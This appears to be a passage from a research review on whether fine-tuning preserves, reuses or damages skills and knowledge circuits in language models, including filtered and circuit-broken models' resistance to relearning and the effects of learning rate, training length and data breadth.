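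They also applied circuit breaking to filtered models, which gave a control with the same later training as the suppressed model. These models resisted relearning about as well as models that were only filtered, or perhaps slightly better.

These experiments concern knowledge, which may be easier to filter out than a skill, because a list of terms can identify documents about a subject but not every text that helps a model learn to count or keep track of objects. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt.

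### What may differ in larger models

Jain and colleagues limited their conclusions to low learning rates, and their compiled models showed signs of permanent damage at the highest rate. Developers may train a model in several stages with different rates and methods, so we can't infer what the whole process preserves from one stage at a low rate.

The length of fine-tuning may also matter, but length alone is a poor predictor of how much a model changes. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the grammar models for 10,000 steps. Wang and colleagues used at most about 500, judging by their dataset and batch sizes, and still found large changes in the circuits. A model that has to learn a new task may change more in a few hundred steps than a model that can reuse an old skill does in thousands.

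Narrow training data could make old skills look safer than they are, because it may allow a shortcut like counting a's and adding one. Training on many tasks at once might rule out such shortcuts, as breaking the link between the letter counts did. It might also require several new tasks to use the same components, which could damage an old skill that depended on them. But a broad mixture may include examples of the old skill and so help preserve it. We can't predict from experiments with one task which effect would be stronger.

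The small-model studies varied how often a skill appeared in pretraining, which strongly affected whether fine-tuning reused it. Prakash and colleagues couldn't do this with LLaMA-7B, so we don't know whether its circuit survived because the skill was common in pretraining or because fine-tuning on arithmetic would have left it unchanged either way. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models and training data. Researchers could count how often a subject appears in the data, then probe and prune models that did and didn't learn about it.
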